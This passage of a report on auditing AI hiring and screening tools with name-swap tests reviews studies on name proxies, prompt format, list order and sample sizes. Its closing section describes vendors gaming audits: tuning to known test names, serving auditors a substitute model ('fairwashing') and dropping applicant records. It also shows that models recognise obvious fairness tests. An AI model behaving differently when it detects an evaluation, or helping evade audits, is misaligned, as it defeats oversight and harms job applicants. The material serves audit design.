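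This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's gameplay for 330 days and reused it, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Some people may also have been poor candidates for everything they applied for. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. But under realistic assumptions about where people apply, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every tool below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the tools' decisions had been independent.

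An auditor could check for this by running one set of profiles through several employers' configurations and counting the candidates who fail all of them. The auditor would need the employers' cooperation but no data on real applicants.

### What else a name suggests

When a tool does receive names, the swap test measures its response to everything a name suggests, not only race. Morla and colleagues' ten volunteers judged the person to be of lower social status in 56 percent of their ratings of Black names, and never for a White name. They judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings, and they found Black names less familiar than the others. The researchers accept that their results reflect all of these associations, and they do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race.

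Ease of pronunciation was harder to rule out as the reason White men scored lowest in the hiring tests. The researchers had expected White names to be the easiest to say, but volunteers found White men's names harder than the average of the other groups. When the researchers dropped the names containing the hardest surname, Schroeder, the direction held in three of the four affected results, which is weak evidence against pronunciation as the cause.

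Language models differ in how strongly they associate names with social class. Of the four models that rated Morla and colleagues' list, one rated 93 percent of the Black names as lower status and another rated none of them that way. Class could therefore seriously confound a swap test of one model but barely affect a test of another.

A model that associates a surname with social status may not act on that association when it makes decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested this with Chilean surnames, some of them strongly linked to the country's elite. When forced to guess, seven of eight models gave people with elite surnames clearly higher odds of a prestigious school or university background than people with common ones. The models then scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid under both kinds of surname.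 For five models, an equivalence test showed that any difference in scores between the two was within a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, and none consistently favoured the elite. The study covered too few models to establish whether stronger associations lead to larger effects on decisions, but two of the models with the strongest associations showed almost no effect.

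This is somewhat reassuring about class discrimination, but it concerns surnames in one country. Every candidate also had clear evidence of merit, which may make a model less likely to rely on a name.

First names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) built a large set of artificial résumés, with first names drawn from American birth records according to the applicant's age and sex. A tester who compares a name popular in the 1950s with one popular in the 1990s is testing age as well as the intended trait.

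The remedy is to choose names from different racial groups that people have rated similarly for status, familiarity, age and birthplace. If the callback gap shrinks with the matched names, part of the original gap seems to have been a reaction to something other than race.

### Can a tester switch race?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and the philosopher Lily Hu would object to that last inference. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that an experimenter can change a person's race while leaving the rest of the person as it was. On her account, race is a position in a set of social relations. It consists partly of where people live, which schools they attend, what others expect of them and what their names mean to a stranger, and without these there is nothing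 left for an experimenter to switch.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a similar case about sex in a 2020 paper. Fairness researchers often draw diagrams with an arrow from sex to features such as a person's choice of university department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these features are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, not effects of sex, so no intervention can change sex and leave those features unchanged.

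This objection affects how testers build matched pairs. Suppose the model scores Lakisha lower because it infers from her name that she is poor. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of race will look for Black names that do not suggest poverty. But if the association between Black names and poverty is part of what race means in America, this removes some of the discrimination the test was meant to measure. Holding other details fixed can also distort the result. A Black applicant with exactly Emily's schools, clubs and summer jobs may be unusual, so the model's response to her may be weak evidence of how it treats most Black applicants.

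The best reply is that a swap test need not claim to change anyone's race. Morla and colleagues describe a name as only "a surface proxy for perceived demographics", and reacting to perceived race may be exactly what the law forbids. If an employer rejects an application because the name sounds Black, a court can recognize the discrimination without a theory of race, and the same is true if software lowers the application's score for that reason.

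That reply is convincing when a test finds a gap, but less helpful when it finds none. A tool whose output doesn't change with the name Lakisha may still penalise a historically Black college, a church group or a way of writing, and in Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's view those reactions are as much about race as a reaction to the name. Testers can report results for status-matched names alongside results for ordinary ones, explain what they held fixed, and test those other signs of race too.

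### Signs of group membership without a name

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 language models would respond to such signs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names, one for each of 100 real job advertisements, and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a sex and one of four ethnic groups. They deliberately chose stereotypes, such as mosque volunteering for a Malay applicant and baking for a woman.

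The models identified the intended ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. They also tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian applicants above Malay and Indian ones, and when they scored applicants individually, men scored higher than women in every ethnic group. The gap between the highest- and lowest-placed groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. A club or hobby can also be relevant to the job, since robotics might suggest an interest in technology, so the researchers ran a check in which they changed only the stated language. None of the advertisements required a language, yet the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested.

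An employer may not be able to hide an applicant's ethnicity by deleting the line about languages. Ethnicity became nearly impossible to guess once the researchers removed that line, but they had already removed the other clues, so they never found out what those clues reveal by themselves. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. Nine models still identified the intended background 76 percent of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and right between 9 and 69 percent of the time when the clues were faint, depending on the model.

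The models hardly used their guesses. Scores for minority applicants differed from those for Anglo applicants by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When the researchers forced the models to choose between two résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first. One of these comparisons with Anglo applicants produced an impact ratio of 0.39, but the disparity disappeared once ties were allowed.

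These two studies disagree, and the Australian result is weaker than it looks on what matters most to applicants, whether they get shortlisted. Every base résumé met all the mandatory requirements, and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so a clue had little chance of changing a decision. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses to avoid this. But their clues were much cruder than what most people put on a résumé, and they warn that the size of the gaps does not estimate real discrimination.

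The wording of a résumé can also reveal the applicant's sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Sex remained easy to predict after the researchers removed personal details and replaced gendered words, because the models kept choosing a few terms for one sex, including some as neutral as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker). Ethnicity was much harder to predict. An applicant who has a chatbot write her résumé may therefore send a sign of her sex that neither she nor the employer can see, and a tester who swaps only the name would leave it in place.

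Dialect is probably the most troubling sign of this sort. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a 2024 *Nature* study by Hofmann and colleagues showing that models make covertly racist decisions from dialect alone. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. Few people write a résumé in dialect, but a tool that scores interview transcripts receives the applicant's own speech. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which models rated Indian interview transcripts below British ones because of linguistic features.

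Universities are a harder case because they are both a sign of background and a possible qualification. Tan and colleagues also cite work in which recent models showed less bias by race and sex than older ones but still had significant biases related to education. Swapping one university for another can reveal a preference between them, but it can't show whether the employer is entitled to that preference.

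Most testers attach a name to a résumé at random. Yu and colleagues instead used national surveys to build 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and home states vary with race and sex roughly as they do in the American workforce. They then split the difference in scores between two groups into a part that runs through education and experience, a part that runs through names and addresses, and a remainder. This lets an auditor see effects that cancel out. In 6 of their 120 combinations of model, job, trait and résumé format, the remainder and the other two parts had opposite signs and the total difference was close to zero, so an impact ratio would not have revealed these effects.

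The method depends on a decision about which features are legitimate. Yu and colleagues count education as legitimate, but the Supreme Court struck down an education requirement in *Griggs*. They also have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias planted on purpose. Even so, it comes closer than a swap test to measuring disparate impact in the legal sense, and an employer that knew its applicants' race and sex could use the method on real applications.

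### Traits that need their own cue

Names reveal little or nothing about disability, religion or pregnancy, so a tester has to signal these traits another way. The simplest is to state them, as Wang, Shen and Thaler did for disability.

Their more detailed results show that the choice of résumé can hide a penalty. The models gave disabled candidates less additional credit for good qualifications than they gave women and Black candidates. When a profile contained no work history, post-trained models marked all three groups down further, and disabled candidates the most. A tester who uses only complete, well-qualified résumés would miss that part of the penalty. The researchers also examined the safety examples used to train the Olmo 3 models and found 40 percent less material advocating equality for disabled people than equivalent material on race. If developers have worked hardest on race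 and sex, finding no bias when names are swapped is a poor guide to how a model treats other traits.

Disability also differs from race because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, so treating everyone identically can be illegal. Suppose a tremor slows an applicant down in a timed game, and the tool gives her the same low score as anyone else who plays slowly. A swap test that adds or removes the word "disabled" would miss this problem. An auditor has to check whether applicants can request an adjustment, and whether the score changes when they get one.

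A swap test cannot change a candidate's age alone. Testers usually signal age with graduation dates, but moving a graduation from 2015 to 1990 leaves 25 more years to fill. The older candidate then has either much more experience or a long gap, and a model might reasonably respond to either. Morla and colleagues left age out of their test partly because it would need a different kind of manipulation. One solution is to build several older versions of the same person, for example one with a full career history and one that lists only the last ten years, and check whether the model rates all of them lower.

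Religion is easily confused with ethnicity. Tan and colleagues' mosque volunteer also spoke Malay, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. A better pair would keep the name and languages the same and compare volunteering at a mosque with doing the same work for a secular charity.

Pregnancy seldom appears on a résumé. It may come up in an interview transcript, a conversation with a recruiting chatbot or a request to delay a start date, none of which a test of résumé scoring would cover. The tester has to put the cue where the system would encounter it, which can mean testing a later stage of hiring.

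A career gap can be a sign of motherhood, illness or a prison sentence. Swapping the stated reason, such as parental leave for a year of travel, shows whether the model reacts to the reason. A penalty that applies to every gap works like the credential at the start of this section, because its effect on women depends on how many more women than men have gaps.

### Treating everyone alike and choosing badly

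A model can also pass all of these swaps and still be bad at choosing people. If such a model also disadvantages a group, the employer will struggle to defend its use in a disparate impact case.

This is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs for which the answer is known. Starting from 186 real job advertisements, they had language models write résumés that met the requirements, then made a second version of each by deleting one, two or three required qualifications or adding the same number of preferred ones. The stronger candidate in each pair has all the qualifications of the weaker one and at least one more. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

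The ranges in the table reflect two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger candidate, three apart | Share of all errors that picked the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 12% |
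| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |

In eight of the nine models, most errors were refusals to choose. GPT-5 almost never picked the weaker candidate, but Llama 3.1 8B often did. A refusal still hurts the stronger candidate if the employer needs a ranked list, because something else has to break the tie. Newer and larger models generally did better, so current ones would probably improve on these figures.

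Accuracy fell by 9 points on average when the researchers used anonymised real résumés from Reddit, which are messier. Real applicants also seldom differ only by a list of extra skills. One may have more experience and the other a better degree, and the test does not cover that choice.

When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors affected men and women about equally, and Black and White candidates about equally. When the candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose, but many models chose anyway. They sometimes invented reasons, such as better formatting when the two résumés looked alike.

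Accuracy on such pairs does not guarantee consistency either. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), a pilot-scale study of open models, found that the models best at ranking candidates still reversed a large share of their decisions when researchers reworded a résumé without changing the skills in it. If the pattern holds more widely, applicants who can pay for help with their wording have an advantage that swapping names would not detect.

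An auditor can easily add Castleman and colleagues' pairs to a swap test by using the employer's own job advertisements. Checking whether the tool picks people who do the job well requires performance records, which employers have only for the people they hired. To learn about the others, an employer could give recruiters a small random sample of the applications its tool rejected, without the scores, and count how many they would have interviewed.

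## How far does the result depend on the prompt?

Gao and colleagues asked all fourteen models the same short question and accepted only a yes or a no. An employer's tool might ask for a score, rank forty applications, or begin its prompt with a page about the company's culture. If such details change how a model responds to names, a result from one prompt is weak evidence about a tool that uses a different one.

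Rewording the question without changing its meaning had almost no effect on the gap between groups in a careful hiring test. But a model that showed no bias can show it after larger changes, such as forcing a choice between two similar candidates, changing the order in which candidates appear, or adding realistic information about the employer.

### Rating candidates singly and ranking them side by side

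*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had fourteen models judge invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The claimants' names suggested their race and sex. In one format a model rated a single appeal from 1 to 5, in another it ranked several appeals, and in a third it divided $10,000 among several appeals.

Asian claimants were the only group that clearly went from an advantage to a penalty when the models ranked appeals instead of rating them one at a time. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below White claimants on average, the equivalent of losing one place in every fifteen lists. Hispanic claimants also ranked slightly lower, though that could be chance, and Black claimants had neither an advantage nor a penalty.

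Lukk argues that earlier audits disagree because their formats differ. The best example is a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when considering one person at a time. But format can't be the whole explanation. Of six earlier audits Lukk lists that showed models only one person at a time, two found a preference for historically disadvantaged groups and four found the opposite.

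Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's pattern carries over to hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models either rated an application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked a group of four applications. In each area and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

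The equivalence tests check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a set margin, which shows how large a difference this null result rules out. The margins were the largest ranking penalty and the rating advantage for Black claimants in Lukk's study. The table compares Black names with White names.

| Area | Could ratings differ by 0.090 points? | Could rankings differ by 0.067 places? |
|---|---|---|
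| Hiring | No, the difference is below 0.084 | No, the difference is below 0.052 |
| Lending | No, the interval ends at 0.074 | Yes, the test reliably detects only 0.132 or more |
| Triage | No, the interval ends at 0.021 | Yes, the test reliably detects only 0.232 or more |

In lending, the study might miss a ranking penalty almost twice as large as the one Lukk found, and in triage it might miss one more than three times as large. Detecting a penalty of the size Lukk found would take about four times as many rankings in lending and twelve times as many in triage.

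The hiring result concerns Black names, but the ranking penalty in Lukk's study fell on Asian claimants. For Asian names in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate of the shift between rating and ranking has an interval from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, which is far too wide to rule out an effect as small as Lukk's.

They also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower than White ones and Black claimants rated 0.193 points higher, the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero. The results may therefore depend on the material being evaluated, possibly because a plea for rent money offers little basis for judgment except sympathy, whereas a résumé lists qualifications.

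Another possible reason is that Lukk's ranking prompt did not allow ties. Vohra and Ravikiran's did, and they suggest that forcing an order may have produced part of the penalty. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because Lukk found a larger penalty for Asian claimants in lists where each claimant had a different story (0.075 places) than in lists where the stories were identical (0.050). Vohra and Ravikiran's models also never gave a tie in lists of varied applications, even though the prompt allowed it.

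Lukk's third format shows that the make-up of a list can affect the result. When four appeals differed only in the name, most models gave everyone $2,500. When the stories differed too, the average gap between White claimants and another group rose from $36 to $121, about 5 percent of an equal share. Part of the increase may be noise, because varied stories make the amounts vary more and Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. The models may also have recognised the identical stories as a test, a possibility a later section examines.

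### Choosing between two similar candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. The test covered 70 professions and produced about 30,700 usable answers.

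Whether a tester finds bias can depend on the prompt format. When 22 models chose between a man and a woman, they picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and every model significantly favoured women. But when the same models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only slightly higher and no single model showed a significant difference.

These results are compatible. Two similar candidates will often get the same whole-number score, which hides a faint preference. A forced choice doesn't allow ties, so the same preference can decide it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests of gender bias, counting a model's choices tends to show more bias than measuring the probabilities behind them. With its randomness turned off, a model that assigns 55% probability to one answer and 45% to the other gives the first answer every time.

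Small changes to the labels mattered too. Adding a line stating each candidate's sex raised the women's share to 58.9 percent. Adding pronouns after one candidate's name raised that candidate's share to 53 percent. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3 percent of the time. If a tester had used those labels to hide the candidates' sex and always given A to the men, the preference for the letter would have looked like a preference for men.

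The order of the CVs had a larger effect than sex. The models chose the first CV 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured it. Because the woman came first in half of the prompts, the two overall percentages imply that the models chose her about 70 percent of the time when she came first and about 43 percent when she came second. A tester who always listed the man first would have concluded that these models favour men.

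Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller effect of order. The application listed first finished 0.11 places higher on average, or one place in every nine lists. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that order matters more. Their four applications differed in quality, which gave the models a better reason than order to prefer one.

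Testers can cancel the effect of list position by giving each group every position equally often, as both studies did, but an employer's software may not do this. If it lists applicants alphabetically, a model that favours the top of the list will favour people whose surnames begin with A or B, and the share of such surnames differs between ethnic groups. A swap test that rotates the positions would miss the resulting disadvantage to groups with fewer of those surnames.

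The result can also depend on whether the person is chosen for a benefit or a harm. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in a range of scenarios. They chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage, but 48.7 percent of the time for harms such as dismissal or eviction. Their tendency to choose the first-listed person also largely disappeared for harms. A tool that picks people to reject may therefore behave differently from one that picks people to interview, although Rozado's scenarios also differed in other ways.

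Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference between women and men in any format. They allowed ties, used candidates of unequal quality and tested newer models, and any of these could explain why their result differs from Rozado's. The evidence is strongest for ties, because the disparity Chen and Xiao found in forced choices disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

The right format depends on the tool. If a tool has to pick ten people out of a hundred similar ones, a test that allows ties could understate its bias. A forced choice could overstate the bias of a tool that scores each application separately.

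### Bare prompts and realistic ones

An employer can tell the model not to discriminate, and earlier studies found that this works. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested whether four such instructions still work in a prompt more like one an employer would use. One was a short reminder of the law. Another, taken from a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal consequences for favouring or penalising any group.

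When prompts included these instructions but no company details, four models with public weights showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then kept the instructions and added a company's name, its locations and text from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Results also shifted in favour of women, though usually by less.

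Removing the page's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference to the gap. Requiring a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed it, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. Across all combinations of model, company and instruction, the largest gap was 15 points.

Part of the explanation may be that the realistic prompts made the models stricter. In the bare prompts, the four public models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates, so a name could make little difference. With the company information, Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 percent and Gemma 3 12B's from 86 to 54 percent. The anti-bias instructions may have looked effective in the bare prompts partly because nearly everyone got an interview.

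Other studies have not always found this effect. In *Minimal But Conditional*, described earlier, language about cultural fit left the racial gaps very small. This may be because newer models are less sensitive to such context, or because real company pages differ from researchers' imitations of them. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result doesn't settle the question, because their prompts contained only a short instruction and the applications, with no employer.

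Making a model reason first is not a dependable remedy either. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on extended reasoning in two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. But Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could increase it in some models. The rationales also don't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

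They had more success altering the models internally. They found the patterns in a model's internal numbers that distinguish Black from White candidates and men from women, and set them to a neutral midpoint. This usually cut the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5, in every prompt they tried. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it.

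### Rewording the same question

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their rating instruction in two ways. One rewording appeared to penalise Black names only because those names had landed on weaker applications, the error described earlier. On shared applications, the two rewordings changed the racial gap by 0.01 and 0.02 points on the five-point scale, with intervals within 0.08 of zero. A fresh run that gave every group the same applications confirmed this. They also had the models submit decisions as software commands instead of text, as many products do, and found no significant racial gap there either.

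Studies of stereotypes suggest much greater sensitivity to the prompt. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) gave 26 open models multiple-choice questions that tempt them to rely on stereotypes. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which was the secretary. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype.

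The researchers wrote ten versions of the prompt, which differed only in the instruction (two versions had none) and in whether the answer letters were capitals. On questions about gender, the gap between a model's highest and lowest bias scores ranged from 2.5 points for one model to 22 for another. Adding four solved examples cut the 22-point gap to 2 points but left a different model with a gap of 20.

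Some of this may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much apparent sensitivity to prompts arises when researchers match answers rigidly or compare the probabilities of preset answers, as Hida and colleagues did. Models looked more consistent when another model judged what their answers meant. But hiring software that accepts only "yes" or "no" is also rigid, so the problem could still affect applicants.

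Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, separated the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. Across five equivalent wordings of the question, a model changed its answer to a statement at least once in 17.1 percent of cases. The figure was 10.5 percent across three wordings and 6.3 percent across three runs of one identical prompt. Over three answers, rewording therefore added about 4 percentage points of instability.

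These findings are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's because a swap test gives both members of a matched pair the same instruction, which cancels much of the effect of its wording. If a rewording makes the model stricter, both applications score lower, and the gap between them changes only if the model becomes stricter towards one name than the other. Rewording can shift a stereotype score more directly because that score does not compare matched pairs.

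Changing the criterion is different from rewording it. When Lukk told models to fund the people "most deserving of support", the median funding gap between people whose hardship had an outside cause and people who had caused their own rose from $165 to $381. Lukk reports this for the causes of hardship, not for race. But an employer who adds "culture fit" or "top 10 percent" to a prompt also changes the criterion, and two paraphrases in one area can't show that such changes are harmless.

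### How many prompts are enough?

None of these studies shows how far the results of swap tests in hiring depend on the prompt. The closest evidence comes from Gan and colleagues, who defined a model's bias as its average score across 360 prompts. The prompts covered 18 conditions, such as answering as a policy maker or in a sceptical tone. They then simulated smaller audits of 200 answers each and measured how far the results fell from that average. The last column gives the share of model pairs that the smaller audit ranked in the wrong order.

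| Conditions covered by 200 answers | Average error in points | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.28 | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.80 | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.85 | 5.7% |

Spreading the same number of answers over more conditions cut the error by more than four-fifths. Picking 200 combinations of prompt and statement at random did almost as well as covering the 18 conditions systematically. The error was still falling at 18 conditions, so the study doesn't show how many are enough. The last row also understates the error, because it compares an audit that covers all 18 conditions with the average of those same 18.

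A tester can estimate the right number for a swap test from two sources of error. One is the limited number of matched pairs, and the other is the limited number of prompts:

typical error in the average callback gap ≈ √(s² / k + p / n)

Here k is the number of prompts, s is how much the true gap typically varies from one prompt to another, n is the total number of pairs and p is the flip rate. Suppose the tester has 5,000 pairs, 5.8 percent of them flip, and the gap typically varies by 2 points between prompts. The typical error is 2.0 points with one prompt, 1.1 with 4, 0.6 with 16 and 0.4 with 64. Beyond about 35 prompts, the limited number of pairs adds more error than the limited number of prompts. The 2-point variation is assumed, so a tester would first have to run a few prompts to estimate it.

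The calculation is for testers who want to describe a model in general, such as a developer publishing a result for many customers. They should also report the largest gap for any prompt, because each customer will use a particular prompt rather than an average one.

An employer whose tool uses one fixed prompt should test that prompt, with its own company description, selection criteria, answer format, reasoning setting and cut-off, and need not average over others. If the tool ranks applicants in batches, the test should use batches of the same size, in the order the software would produce. The job does vary in practice, so the employer should spread its pairs over many of its own advertisements instead of running thousands on one.

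Tan and colleagues also conclude that audits have to be specific to the deployment, because the models they tested differed so much. New York City lets several employers rely on one audit, which is risky for a swap test. If one employer tells the tool to accept only the top tenth of applicants and another does not, a clean result for the second is weak evidence about the first.

An employer also has to repeat the test after editing the prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's study, one added instruction to be selective brought back a gap that had disappeared.

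## Can a vendor or a model game the test?

Even a swap test that uses the employer's exact prompt can mislead if the system treats the auditor's candidates differently from real applicants. A vendor might tune its system to pass a test it knows. An employer might give the auditor access to one system and screen applicants with another. Even if no one is dishonest, the model might respond more carefully than usual to an application that looks like a test.

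### Tuning a system to a known test

Vendors can easily find out what a swap test looks like. AgentFairBench's public profiles are free to download, researchers have published lists of tested names, and Lakisha Washington has been a stock name in this literature since 2004. A vendor could train its model on these profiles and names until matched pairs nearly always get the same answer.

That may be a real improvement. If the model has learned to ignore names in general, applicants will no longer lose interviews because of their names. If it has learned to ignore only the published names, applicants with other names are no better off. An auditor can tell which has happened by running the same profiles with published names and with new ones. If 5.8 percent of pairs flip, as they did for GPT-3.5, detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between the two callback gaps takes about 2,300 pairs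 for each set of names.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of fairness after tuning. In an untuned system, a penalty for Black names is a reason to suspect that the system also reacts to other signs of race. Once a vendor has trained away the reaction to names, a name-swap test will find nothing even if the tool still penalises certain clubs, languages or career gaps. Törnberg's finding that models favoured Black names on hireability, while nearly all rated them lower on self-discipline, may be an example. An auditor who knows that a vendor has tuned on names should spend most of the effort testing other signs.

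Some ways of tuning a system to pass the test would make it worse. Morla and colleagues score models on a composite of the flip rate, the spread of scores between groups and the difference in their selection rates. A tool that gave every applicant a score of zero and rejected them all would get a perfect mark. Castleman and colleagues' pairs of stronger and weaker candidates would reveal the problem, because the tool would score both candidates the same.

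### Showing the auditor a different system

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on the road.

A hiring vendor would find this kind of deception easier, because the auditor usually works through an account that the vendor set up. The vendor could answer requests from that account with a version of the tool that ignores names. Researchers call such practices fairwashing.

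An auditor who sees only the answers cannot rule out that the vendor has put a substitute in place of the deployed model. The substitute gives the same answers that an honest vendor with a fair tool would give, so testing 20,000 matched pairs would only measure the substitute more precisely. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can reduce the number of queries needed, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) points out that such methods assume the system answers consistently, which is in doubt here.

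Audits of real applicants have a different weakness, because the employer supplies the records. Suppose a tool advanced 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the employer omits 125 of the rejected Black applicants, the Black selection rate becomes 350 / 875, or 40 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.80, even though every remaining record is genuine.

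*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) works out mathematically how a firm could shift the data just enough to satisfy a fairness measure, then examines how well statistical tests detect the change. These tests need something to compare the firm's file with, so an auditor should get an independent count of applicants, for example from the software that receives the applications.

A swap test avoids this weakness because the auditor invents the candidates. But it makes substitution easier, since a vendor can readily spot thousands of nearly identical résumés.

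### How prior knowledge helps

An auditor who knows the correct answers to some test cases has an advantage, because a firm that changes its answers to look fair may get some of them wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses an auditor who checks the system's accuracy on such cases along with its fairness.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 such cases, 500 from each of two groups, and the firm has to hide a 10-point gap. It must change 50 decisions in one group. If those decisions were correct, the tool's accuracy falls by 5 points, perhaps from 90 to 85 percent. Chance alone would typically move accuracy by about 1 point, so the auditor should notice. The paper gives limits on how much unfairness a firm can hide from this auditor. According to the paper, the auditor must also keep the cases private, because a firm that knew them could answer them correctly and manipulate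 the rest.

Checking accuracy helps much less with a swap test. Both members of a matched pair should get the same answer, so a substitute that ignores names will probably be at least as accurate as the real tool. The auditor needs to know what the real tool decided, whether or not it was correct.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* proposes comparing the answers given to the auditor with a second source that the auditor trusts, even if the two don't match perfectly. In hiring, the second source could be real applicants who share their applications and the decisions they received. The auditor would submit the same applications through the audit account and count how often the decisions differ.

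An auditor can detect a substituted model with a manageable number of applications. Suppose the real tool reacts to names as GPT-3.5 did, and the vendor substitutes a version that differs only in ignoring them. The substitute changes one of the two decisions in each pair that used to flip, so it disagrees with the real tool on about 2.9 percent of applications. Repeated runs of the same tool also disagree, at a rate of 2.3 percent in Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests of a model accessed over the internet at temperature zero. The auditor then has to distinguish a disagreement rate of about 5.2 percent from one of 2.3 percent, which takes about 275 applications. If repeated runs disagree 8.7 percent of the time, as those researchers measured for Claude Haiku, it takes about 800.

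A mismatch could still have an innocent cause. The vendor may have updated the tool since the decisions were made, or a recruiter may have overruled it. Applicants usually learn only whether they got an interview, not what the software recommended.

### Models that recognise a test

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their five models could identify the audit's purpose. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. One version of the question was open-ended, and the other offered five options: routine processing, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, synthetic data generation, or "cannot determine".

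| What the request contained | Called a fairness test in the model's own words | Chose "fairness test" from the list |
|---|---|---|
| One application under four names from different racial groups | 89% | 100% |
| One application in four versions that differed in a hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Four applications of different quality, with names from different racial groups | 2% | 70% |
| Four applications of different quality, with names from a single group | 5% | 74% |
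| A single application | 0% | about 50% |

The models nearly always recognised the obvious matched sets in the first row. The sets in the third row were camouflaged so that no single request looked like a comparison of races, and the models hardly ever described them as a fairness test unprompted.

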